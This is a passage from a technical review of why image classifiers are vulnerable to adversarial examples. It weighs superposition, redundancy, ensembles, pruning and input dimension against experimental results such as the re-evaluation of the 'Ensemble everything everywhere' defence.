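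That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores. PGD follows gradients, so the two should agree whether or not the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the formula alone does not show that superposition is the source of the vulnerability. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, matched the formula less well in the largest network, with a cosine of 0.55.

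Removing the superposition is a better test. When the middle layer had as many units as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. When Stevinson and colleagues forced just one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes left its inputs alone. Robust accuracy also fell steadily as they packed more classes into the same width:

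| Width of the middle layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 units | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, robust accuracy is below 100%, presumably because mistakes on clean inputs and perturbations that change the true label also lower it. The table is good evidence that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability in these networks.

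Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension in their toy networks. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large afterward. Elhage and colleagues had tried this briefly and also found less superposition, but eliminating it required attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

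Less superposition might be only a side effect of adversarial training. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy network but gave 30 features large values and 70 features small ones. The 70 small features stood in for the fragile patterns that other researchers call non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at every sparsity level tested, while standard training dropped none at the two sparsest levels. On this account, the network becomes robust by discarding features that an attacker can easily fake, which leaves more dimensions for the rest.

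The result was close to inevitable, though. At the sparsest setting, the attacker's budget was roughly 1, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. An attacker could erase or add such a feature at will, so the network gained little by representing it. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition without acting on interference directly, but not how often this happens in image classifiers.

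### Why attacks transfer between networks

Goodfellow and colleagues put the transfer of attacks down to networks learning similar weights. Stevinson and colleagues offer a more precise version, in which only the angles between feature directions have to match. If a rotation Q turns all the directions of one network into those of another, the best perturbation for the second is

(QWₑ)ᵀ Q(w_k − w_j) = WₑᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

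because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The two networks can have completely different weights and still share their best attacks.

The data partly determine these angles, since a network does better if features that often occur together interfere little. The researchers tested this under three conditions. For each, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and compared all 45 pairs. The similarity figures below are for six classes in two dimensions, and a similarity of 1 means identical angles.

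| How inputs for different classes occur together | Similarity of angles | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.18 | 5% |
| In fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| In a ring, with neighbours often present together | 0.92 | 98% |

Shared geometry can make attacks transfer between networks, but attacks can also transfer without it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function through different internal representations. Any change to the input changes both networks' outputs identically, but a change to the internal activations carries over only if the representations align. Transfer between image classifiers is therefore evidence that they compute similar functions, and superposition is only one possible reason for the similarity.

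Results from adversarially trained networks are hard to reconcile with the interference account. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found almost no similarity between the image regions to which different standard classifiers were sensitive. Adversarially trained classifiers did share sensitive regions, even across architectures, and ordinary PGD attacks transferred better among them. McNeal and Ratan Murty found a similar pattern in models of visual cortex. If adversarial training reduces superposition and superposition makes attacks transfer, attacks should transfer less well among adversarially trained classifiers than among standard ones.

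Gorton and Lewis found that their robust toy networks had less superposition but kept a similar arrangement of directions, which might partly explain this. Studies are also hard to compare because researchers still lack consistent and fair ways to measure transfer, according to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

### Narrow layers in image classifiers

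To test the idea on images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer and trained it on CIFAR-10. For each successful attack, they correlated how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score with how much that class's direction overlapped with the difference between the target and source directions. They excluded the target and source classes, which would have inflated the correlation.

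The table gives the average correlation between the lists, the average overlap between classes (the absolute value of the cosine), and three accuracies. The attacks had a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, and the corruptions were ordinary ones such as blur and noise.

| Width of the layer | Overlap between classes | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy |
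|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

In narrow layers, an attack that makes a network classify a truck as a car shifts the scores for horse and ship too, as the overlaps between features predict. In a ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual score changes also fell as the layer widened, from 0.80 to 0.33. Clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 97%, so poor accuracy in the narrowest networks does not explain the trend.

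Some of the correlation follows from the set-up. The change in each class's score is roughly the dot product of that class's direction with the shift that the perturbation causes in the narrow layer. With only two units, a shift that raises the target's score relative to the source's can point in only a limited range of directions, so the two lists are likely to agree. With ten units, the class directions barely overlap, so there is little pattern to match.

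Widening the layer from 2 to 10 units cut the overlap to a fifth of its original value, but robust accuracy, a more direct test, rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Among images that the network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly afterward fell from 20% to 15%. An overlap of 0.12 is also about as low as one would expect, since ten directions that point as far apart as possible have pairwise cosines of −1/9.

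Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity, because accuracy on corrupted images did depend on width. That seems right, but the figures also suggest that crowding in this layer is not the main cause of vulnerability. Interference might still have most of its effect in earlier layers, which the experiment did not widen.

A layer can also be crowded even if it has many units. The researchers trained the same transformer without the inserted layer, leaving 384 units before the class scores, and increased the weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. They then counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the layer's activations.

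| Weight decay | Directions in use | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

With strong weight decay, the 384-unit layer behaved like one with fewer than ten, so the number of units in a layer is a poor guide to how many dimensions its features have to share. This does not establish that weight decay makes networks less robust, because the correlation describes the shape of the attacks and not how easily they succeed.

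### Measuring superposition in a trained network

Researchers don't know the features in a real classifier's hidden layers in advance, so they estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of candidate features active, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

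Gorton and Lewis infer that the robust networks have less superposition. More superposition should make reconstruction harder, because there are more features to model and more interference between them. They could not think of another change that would make reconstruction easier.

A lower autoencoder error could go along with more crowding, because a short list of features can more easily rebuild activations that vary along fewer directions. Strong weight decay reduced the number of directions in the vision transformer, and the attacks there followed the overlaps more closely. Shi and colleagues also note that nobody has tested the confounding factors in this measure. It is unclear which layers the autoencoders used, because Gorton and Lewis give widths of 256 to 2,048 for the four stages, while those of a standard ResNet-18 run from 64 to 512.

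They also found that adversarial images activate more candidate features. In the last stage, PGD raised the average number from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack raised it only to 128. One would expect this if PGD exploits interference. But PGD may also push activations far from the autoencoder's training data, which could itself activate extra features.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to count the features. They used each candidate feature's share pᵢ of the total activation to calculate an effective number of features:

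F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

F is 50 when 50 features have equal shares, just as the effective rank in GRAPE is 50 when 50 directions do. Dividing F by the number of units gives a measure of superposition. In toy networks, this measure correlated at 0.94 with one calculated directly from the weights.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise or lower the number of features, F, depending on the task and the network. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce F. It increased F by up to a factor of two with two classes, but often reduced it with ten classes, by up to 60%. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features while deep layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width.

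They conclude that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while networks short of capacity do so by dropping them. This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes could leave a ResNet-18 short of capacity. But it would also mean that a network can become robust without reducing superposition.

F is an uncertain measure. It changes with the settings of the autoencoder, which can split one feature into several. It also counts features without measuring the angles between them, so a network could gain features and still become harder to attack, depending on how they are arranged. The two studies disagree about what adversarial training does to superposition, and neither measures interference directly.

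### A possible main cause or one of several

Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They argue that it could explain why the perturbations look like noise, why they transfer between networks, and why robust networks lose clean accuracy, since giving up superposition means representing fewer features. However, they accept that there may be other causes and that they cannot measure how much superposition contributes without a way to change it in real networks. Elhage and colleagues were more hesitant and noted that other convincing theories of adversarial examples do not involve superposition.

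Stevinson and colleagues make the narrower claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. They suggest that this weakness is interference between features in networks short of capacity, and that it may be something else in other networks.

Their position fits the evidence better. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed needs only one direction to separate two classes, yet small changes to its input fool it. Combining all the pixels into one number does not count as superposition, because features in superposition must be approximately recoverable from the layer, and an image cannot be recovered from one number. Superposition is therefore not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Whether it is the main cause in deep image classifiers is still open, but the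 nearly constant robust accuracy of the vision transformers is evidence against this, at least for the final layer.

### Why more parameters need not remove superposition

If superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability, enlarging a network may not help. Extra depth adds parameters but no width, and extra width may go unused, as it did under strong weight decay. Wider layers can also represent more features. Elhage and colleagues point out that when features are sparse, superposition can minimize a network's loss even with unlimited data. Standard training therefore does not push a larger network to use its new dimensions to separate the features it already has.

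Stevinson and colleagues expect the number of features to keep growing with network size in general tasks such as predicting text, where many rare concepts are useful. Larger language models do need sparse autoencoders with more candidate features. Image classifiers with ten classes may run out of useful features sooner, although the wider ResNet-18 networks that Bereska and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 gained more features.

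Crowding could get worse as networks grow. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the number of dimensions but roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Shi and colleagues describe a lower bound for networks that must be able to perform any of a family of simple logical tasks. Such a network needs at least about n log n bits of parameters to compute n features. Under this bound, the number of features could grow almost as fast as the number of parameters, so a network twice as wide could have nearly twice as many features per dimension.

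A cleaner test would change the width while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Kong's group (2026) came close to this in work described by Shi and colleagues. The group split neurons into several with fewer connections each, which widened the layers without adding nonzero weights. Accuracy improved and individual neurons responded to fewer unrelated features, though splitting the connections at random worked almost as well. Attacking such networks would show whether extra width makes them more robust at a fixed parameter count.

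## Redundant units, weights and pathways

The extra units in a wider layer can duplicate existing features rather than add new ones, and researchers disagree about whether this redundancy makes a network robust or fragile. One hypothesis is that redundancy protects the network, because when a perturbation misleads one unit or pathway, the others can outweigh it. The opposite hypothesis is that attackers exploit redundancy, because a classifier that responds to many details it does not need can be misled through any of them.

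### What averaging does to a perturbation

Suppose N pathways each compute a score for the same class from the same image, and the network averages the scores. Let gᵢ be the gradient of pathway i's score with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation δ changes that score by gᵢ · δ, so it changes the average by ḡ · δ, where ḡ is the mean of the gradients. If the L2 norm of δ is at most ε, the largest possible change in the average is ε‖ḡ‖.

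If every gradient has length G and every pair of gradients has cosine ρ, then

‖ḡ‖² = (1/N²) [ N G² + N(N − 1) ρG² ]

The first term comes from multiplying each gradient by itself, and the second from the N(N − 1) products of different gradients. Taking the square root gives

‖ḡ‖ = G √( (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N )

The table shows how much of a single pathway's sensitivity is left after averaging.

| Cosine ρ | 2 pathways | 10 pathways | 100 pathways | No limit on pathways |
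|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 44% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 81% | 61% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 92% | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Exact copies of a pathway give no protection. If the gradients of different pathways have a cosine similarity (ρ) of 0.3, averaging ten pathways leaves 61% of the sensitivity of one, and adding more cannot reduce it below √0.3, or about 55%. If one pathway fails at an L2 change of 0.1, ten fail at about 0.16 and a million at about 0.18. Withstanding the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 would require a cosine similarity below 0.04. This is hard to achieve because pathways that all recognise frogs must respond to some of the same evidence. The calculation also assumes that the gradients stay constant, but over larger perturbations an attacker can search for inputs where the gradients align.

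Averaging N pathways reduces noise that arises inside them, even when the pathways are exact copies. If each pathway adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the error of the average has standard deviation σ/√N, so averaging a hundred copies cuts it to a tenth. Random noise in the image reaches every pathway, so averaging reduces its effect only by the factor in the table.

Correlated failures limit voting in a similar way. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if an attack fools the members of an ensemble independently, the chance that it fools the majority falls exponentially with the number of members. A second theorem allows some correlation between their failures. If each of k members fails with probability p and every pair of failures has correlation ρ, the share that fails has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (k −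 1)ρ)/k, with the same factor as before. An attacker who knows the whole ensemble will also look for perturbations that fool the members together, so a correlation measured by attacking one member is too low.

Some defences therefore try to lower ρ directly. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes an earlier method that adds the cosine similarity between members' gradients to the training loss.

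Varying how the members are built may also help. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many distinct perturbations of one image it takes to fool a given share of a pool of MNIST classifiers. They needed substantially more perturbations for a pool that varied in architecture and training than for one whose networks differed only in their random starting weights. Some of this difference may come from members that are individually harder to fool, since only the varied pool included convolutional networks.

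A second experiment largely avoids that problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 networks from the varied pool and trained them further on labels from a single teacher network. Attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before, but fooling 85% of the pool now took far fewer perturbations. Networks can come to share weaknesses without each becoming easier to attack, so an ensemble of them would offer less protection.

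### Duplicate features in adversarially trained networks

The best evidence that redundancy accompanies robustness comes from inside adversarially trained networks. A convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, each a grid of how strongly one filter responds at each place in the image. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, computed the cosine similarity between all the active maps in a layer and grouped those whose similarity exceeded 0.95. They called a map redundant if its group had more than one member, and counted the groups as the effective number of channels.

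Adversarially trained networks had more redundant maps than standard ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The number generally rose with the perturbation budget used in training, and the effect was strongest in large networks. Carletti and colleagues compare this redundancy with error-correcting codes, which add extra symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. They also suggest that the redundancy could explain why adversarial training needs larger networks, since duplicate maps use up channels.

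The measure may exaggerate the duplication. Carletti and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks have more maps that are active almost everywhere in every image. Two such maps can have a high cosine simply because all their values are positive. If both have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and their variations are unrelated, their cosine is about 0.96, which is high enough for them to count as duplicates.

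Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, used a measure that does not have this problem. They picked units at random from a network's last hidden layer, trained a new linear classifier on those units alone, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier that used the whole layer. Their measure of redundancy is

DR = 1 − (smallest number of random units that reaches a share δ of the full accuracy) / (number of units in the layer)

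For a standard ResNet-50 with δ = 0.9, DR was 0.9 on CIFAR-10, so a random tenth of the 2,048 units was enough. On a 102-class set of flower photographs, it was only 0.2. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had more of this redundancy on all four datasets tested. Nanda and colleagues call the redundancy diffused because almost any random subset of sufficient size works equally well.

They trace this to the small number of directions along which the layer's activations vary. Once k was large enough, k randomly chosen units did about as well as the k directions with the most variation. When they retrained the network with a narrower layer, the redundancy fell considerably. A layer can therefore have redundant units even when its features are crowded into a few directions, as in the vision transformers with strong weight decay.

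Both studies compare networks after training, so they cannot show whether redundancy causes robustness or is a by-product of it. Adversarial training might create duplicates because they protect the network, or it might discard fragile features and leave several channels to carry each remaining one. Elimadi found that adversarial training drops exactly the weak features in a toy network, which supports at least the part of the second explanation about discarding fragile features.

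Another experiment by Carletti and colleagues shows that the duplicates alone are not enough. They took an adversarially trained network and retrained only its last layer on clean images. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked with 20-step PGD at the same L2 budget as in training.

| L2 budget | Clean accuracy, original last layer | Clean accuracy, retrained | Robust accuracy, original last layer | Robust accuracy, retrained |
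|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.1% | 82.5% | 51.4% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 72.2% | 33.4% | 20.4% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 67.7% | 22.9% | 8.7% |

Replacing the last layer left the feature maps, including the duplicates, unchanged. But at a perturbation budget of 3, the network lost more than half of its robust accuracy, because the new layer relied on features that predict the class well but are easy to disturb. Robustness therefore depends at least partly on which features the classifier uses.

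A cleaner test would change only the redundancy. Gorton and Lewis came closer to such a test, but for superposition, which they could vary directly in toy networks. Their adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so adversarial training must also increase robustness in some other way. Redundancy could contribute to this extra robustness or merely accompany it.

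Redundancy protects a network against the loss of units. *Shannon observables* (2025) reports that an MNIST classifier generally became more redundant during training and came to depend less on any single unit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, strengthened this effect and made the network more resistant to losing units afterwards. These experiments removed units but did not alter the images. This kind of redundancy cannot be sufficient for adversarial robustness, because standard training already produces it and standard MNIST classifiers still fail under attack.

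### A theorem that blames redundancy

In *One Bit Matters*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018) argue the opposite, that adversarial examples are an abuse of redundancy. They begin with a tiny network that decides whether two binary inputs are equal. They then connect a third input, which has no bearing on the answer, through two weights that can each be −1, 0 or 1. When both weights are 0, the network ignores the third input and makes no mistakes. Every other combination gives wrong answers on four or six of the eight possible inputs. An attacker can therefore exploit an irrelevant input whenever the network has not learned to ignore it.

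Their theorem generalises this idea. It splits a classifier into a feature extractor T and a decision rule g, so that f(x) = g(T(x)). The features are a sufficient statistic if they keep all the information that the image X contains about the class Y. Among all sufficient statistics, the minimal one, T_min, has the lowest entropy H, which is the average number of bits needed to describe it. Redundancy is the surplus:

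R = H(T(X)) − H(T_min(X))

According to the theorem, if T is sufficient and the classifier has adversarial examples, then T is not minimal. Redundancy in this sense is therefore necessary for adversarial examples.

This shows very little, because nearly every useful network meets the condition. If an image fully determines which of ten equally common classes it belongs to, the minimal statistic has about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). Features that also record the background colour or the animal's pose are redundant. This is as true of robust networks as of fragile ones, so the condition does not distinguish between them.

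The theorem is also close to true by definition. An adversarial perturbation does not change an image's true class, so it could not change features that encoded only that class.

Sufficiency is a strong assumption. It requires the features of an attacked image to retain all the information in the image about its true class, so that any error comes only from the decision rule. If the perturbation causes some of that information to be lost in the layers, the theorem does not apply.

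The proof also has gaps. It requires a second set of features to be sufficient, in which every adversarial example has the features of an arbitrary clean image. But if a perturbed truck is given the features of a frog, the information about its class is lost. Giving each adversarial example the features of the clean image it was made from would avoid this. Even then, the entropy falls only if adversarial examples have some probability of occurring in the data, and they may never occur among natural images.

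Wang and colleagues define redundancy in terms of entropy, not duplication. An exact copy of a feature adds no entropy, so a layer with ten copies of every feature is no more redundant by their definition than a layer with one. A feature that records a coin toss adds one bit. Near-duplicate feature maps can therefore raise redundancy as Carletti and colleagues measure it while lowering it by Wang and colleagues' definition.

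The two sets of experiments are compatible because much of the conflict between the two hypotheses arises from one being about irrelevant information and the other about repeated information. Wang and colleagues trained networks on different proportions of adversarial examples and found that the estimated entropy of the last feature maps fell as robustness rose. This would be expected if adversarial training discards irrelevant details and repeats the useful ones.

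Wang and colleagues also argue that adversarial images contain extra bits that overwhelm the network. Their measurements make this doubtful for attacks that search for the smallest successful change, such as Carlini and Wagner's. CIFAR-10 images compressed to an average of 741.4 bytes before an attack and 872.4 bytes after the one-step attack, but only 741.6 bytes after Carlini and Wagner's attack.

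### Several heads on one network

Adding pathways to a network tests the protective hypothesis more directly. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Orthogonal Diversity* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2020) replaces the last layer of a network with several parallel heads, each of which classifies the image from the same features. The training loss penalises overlap between the heads' weights to make them orthogonal, and a further term pushes the features away from each head's decision boundaries. At test time, one head, chosen at random, classifies each image.

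Most of the versions that Fang's group tested had 10 heads. Without adversarial training, an 18-layer ResNet with 10 heads scored 38.6% on CIFAR-10 under the one-step attack, compared with 25.3% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, a version with 40 heads scored 19.1%, compared with 6.4% for the ordinary network. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. But these are weak tests, because the one-step attack often fails where PGD succeeds, and the group's optimisation attack ran for only three iterations at each setting.

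The results with adversarial training are more informative. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. GAIRAT is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary.

| Network and training | Heads added | Ordinary network | Network with several heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 10 | 47.3% | 49.4% |
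| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 10 | 50.0% | 52.1% |
| ResNet-18, GAIRAT | 40 | 36.7% | 45.4% |

The 40-head network gained the most, but it also used a different training method with an unusually low starting point. Fang and colleagues never varied only the number of heads, so their results do not show whether 40 heads are better than 10.

AutoAttack was not adapted to the random choice of head, and this randomness can mislead it. Square Attack, for instance, may keep or reject a random change depending on which head is used. Under Square Attack with an L2 budget of 0.5, the heads raised the WideResNet's accuracy from 73.9% to 83.0%, a far larger gain than under any gradient attack on the same network.

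In tests by Fang and colleagues, a 10-head WideResNet scored 53.8% under ordinary PGD, against 52.1% for the network without extra heads. They also adapted PGD. In one version, each step followed the loss averaged over all the heads, which removes the randomness, and the 10-head network still scored about as well. In another version, they attacked each head separately, and every head by itself was more robust than the ordinary network. The gain of about two points therefore looks real.

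Redundancy at test time does not explain this, however, because only one head produces the output and any of them does equally well alone. Training many heads must have changed the features they share. Orthogonal heads also need not have orthogonal input gradients. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the shared features with respect to the pixels, head weights w₁ and w₂ give the input gradients Jᵀw₁ and Jᵀw₂, which can point in nearly the same direction even when w₁ · w₂ = 0.

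It is also unclear whether orthogonality matters. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that two random sets of several thousand weights are almost orthogonal anyway. When they removed the orthogonality term to test its effect, they also went back to a single head. Testing a network with ten unconstrained heads would have separated the effects of these two changes.

### Ensembles and attacks adapted to them

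Goodfellow and colleagues' ensemble of twelve networks was as fragile as one network, but it simply combined similar members. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) point out that averaging also lets an attacker raise one member's score enough to dominate the rest. Their alternative, CrossMax, first subtracts each member's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts from each class the highest score any member gives it. The final score for a class is the median over members, or the third-highest value in some versions, so one extreme member has little influence.

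On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks was 17 times as high with CrossMax as with standard averaging. The test used two of the attacks in AutoAttack and a perturbation budget of 6/255.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's main defence builds an ensemble out of a single network. It turns each image into four noisy, slightly shifted copies at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4, and feeds all four to the network together. Separate classifiers predict the class from several intermediate layers, and CrossMax combines their predictions. The design is meant to exploit the fact that an attack that changes the last layer's prediction from dog to car may leave the predictions from intermediate layers unchanged. They reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, with no adversarial training. These would have been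 among the best results of the time.

They did not hold under an adapted attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. Each PGD row below adds one change to the previous row.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
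| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD, computed on a version that averages the scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| PGD, with each gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| PGD, with further adjustments to the steps and the loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| The better of two adapted attacks on each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest early drop came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack. CrossMax takes each class score from a single member, and that member keeps changing, so its gradient is unreliable for constructing attacks. Perturbations that fooled the average also fooled the real defence. The intermediate layers therefore did not fail independently when the attacker targeted them all together.

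An early version of the re-evaluation contained a bug that allowed perturbations up to ten times too large, but the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues could not test the network behind the 72% figure because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released it, and they did not test a version with added adversarial training. No one has used an adapted attack to test the gain for ten separate ResNet-18 networks either, but it relies on the same combining rule, so it deserves the same suspicion.

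*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) examined ensembles that classify transformed versions of an image, and also found less robustness than expected when attacks were adapted to the ensemble. Differences between members may still help a little, but testing with attacks that ignore how the members are combined greatly overstates the benefit.

### Removing redundant weights

Pruning sets a chosen share of a network's weights to zero, and the remaining weights are usually trained further. It should make the network more robust if attackers exploit redundant weights, and less robust if those weights protect the network. Modern methods for pruning robust networks account for adversarial attacks when choosing which weights to remove.

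RADMM, which Ye, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from an adversarially trained network. It alternates between lowering the loss on attacked images and pushing the required number of weights towards zero, then removes the smallest weights. HYDRA, from 2020, learns an importance score for each weight from the loss on attacked images and removes the weights with the lowest scores. Both methods then resume adversarial training. The newer HARP also learns how many weights to remove from each layer, while FlyingBird removes and restores weights throughout training.

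*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) re-tested these methods under the same conditions. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. FlyingBird has no separate network from before pruning.

| Method | Before pruning | 90% of weights removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
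| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered robust accuracy by 0.7 to 4.1 points, so most of them contributed little to robustness. Removing them never improved robustness here, so they were not the source of the vulnerability either. Some of the drop with HARP may come from the extra training, because clean accuracy rose from 81.3% to about 83% at the same time.

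Robust accuracy depends a good deal on which weights are removed. Removing the smallest weights left a robust accuracy of 39.7% when 90% of weights were removed and 30.0% when 99% were. Adjusting the share removed from each layer, using a rule that needs little computation, raised these figures to 42.2% and 37.0%. With that rule, this simple method did better than some much more elaborate ones.

Removing whole filters comes closer to testing for duplicate feature maps, because each filter produces one map. With the TwinRep method, robust accuracy fell from 45.6% when half of the weights were removed this way to 44.3% when 90% were removed. With RADMM, it fell from 42.7% to 37.3%. A network can evidently do without most of its filters, but Piras and colleagues did not measure how many of the removed maps were duplicates. The remaining filters could also have become more alike during further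 training.

Results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, are less consistent. HARP's ResNet-18 rose from 42.1% before pruning to 46.0% with 95% of the weights removed, then fell to 34.4% at 99%. The rise is the best evidence here that pruning can help, but it may come from the extra training instead. Piras and colleagues had trouble adapting several methods to SVHN and base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

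AutoAttack was not adapted to each pruning method, but this matters less than it does for ensembles, because a pruned network gives the same answer every time and has ordinary gradients, so standard attacks apply to it directly. Weaker attacks still overstated robustness. The paper that introduced TwinRep reported 49.3% accuracy under PGD with 90% of the weights removed, while Piras and colleagues measured 42.9% under AutoAttack.

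In an earlier study, pruning seemed to make networks more robust without any adversarial training. That study used only a one-step attack, so it only weakly supports the idea that attackers exploit redundant weights.

HARP's smallest network kept 1% of a ResNet-18's weights, about 110,000, and these were enough for a robust accuracy of 45.5%. HARP started with a hundred times as many weights, so size may help partly by making robust solutions easier to reach.

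## Causes that do not depend on network size

Removing 99% of a ResNet-18's weights with HARP reduced its robust accuracy by only four percentage points, so much of a classifier's fragility must have causes other than its size. Other possible causes are the number of pixels in an image, the patterns in the training data, the number of training images, and how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. Some of these are alternatives to the explanations based on size and redundancy, and others combine with them.

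### The number of pixels

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument already implied that larger images give an attacker more small changes to add up. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extended it to deep networks. To a first approximation, an attack with an L∞ budget of ε raises the loss by

ε ‖∇ₓ L‖₁

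which is the budget times the sum of the absolute gradients over all d input values. The damage stays constant as d grows only if the typical gradient per value shrinks like 1/d. In an untrained network it shrinks more slowly. Designers choose the starting weights so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer, and this requires a typical weight of 1/√(number of inputs). If one unit receives every pixel, each gradient is about 1/√d, and d of them add up to √d.

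Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that adversarial vulnerability grows with image size in almost any stack of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLU units. A wider or deeper network has more paths from each pixel to the output, but its smaller starting weights exactly offset them. Vulnerability therefore depends on the size of the image rather than the network, which conflicts with the idea that small networks are fragile because they are small. The theorem does not cover trained or residual networks.

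To test whether the effect survives training, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy did not change, but the gradients grew linearly with the square root of the number of pixels, which rises eightfold over this range, and the networks became more vulnerable. Copied pixels add no information, so the increase in vulnerability came from the networks rather than the images. Strong adversarial training removed the dependence on image size. With real photographs, adversarially trained networks did better on the originals, at 256 pixels a side, than on shrunken copies.

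Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in a random convolutional network with two classes, a single gradient step with an L2 size of order ‖x‖/√d changes the answer with a probability of at least 95%. Here ‖x‖ is the length of the image and d is the number of values in it. For CIFAR-10, 1/√d is 1.8%. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 is similar, at about 1.7% of a typical image's length, or 3.6% once the average colour is subtracted, although the theorem leaves out constants.

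The proof uses three facts about such a network. Its output is typically no larger than a constant a, its slope at the image is at least a constant C, and the slope changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving the image that distance in the direction of steepest descent therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign.

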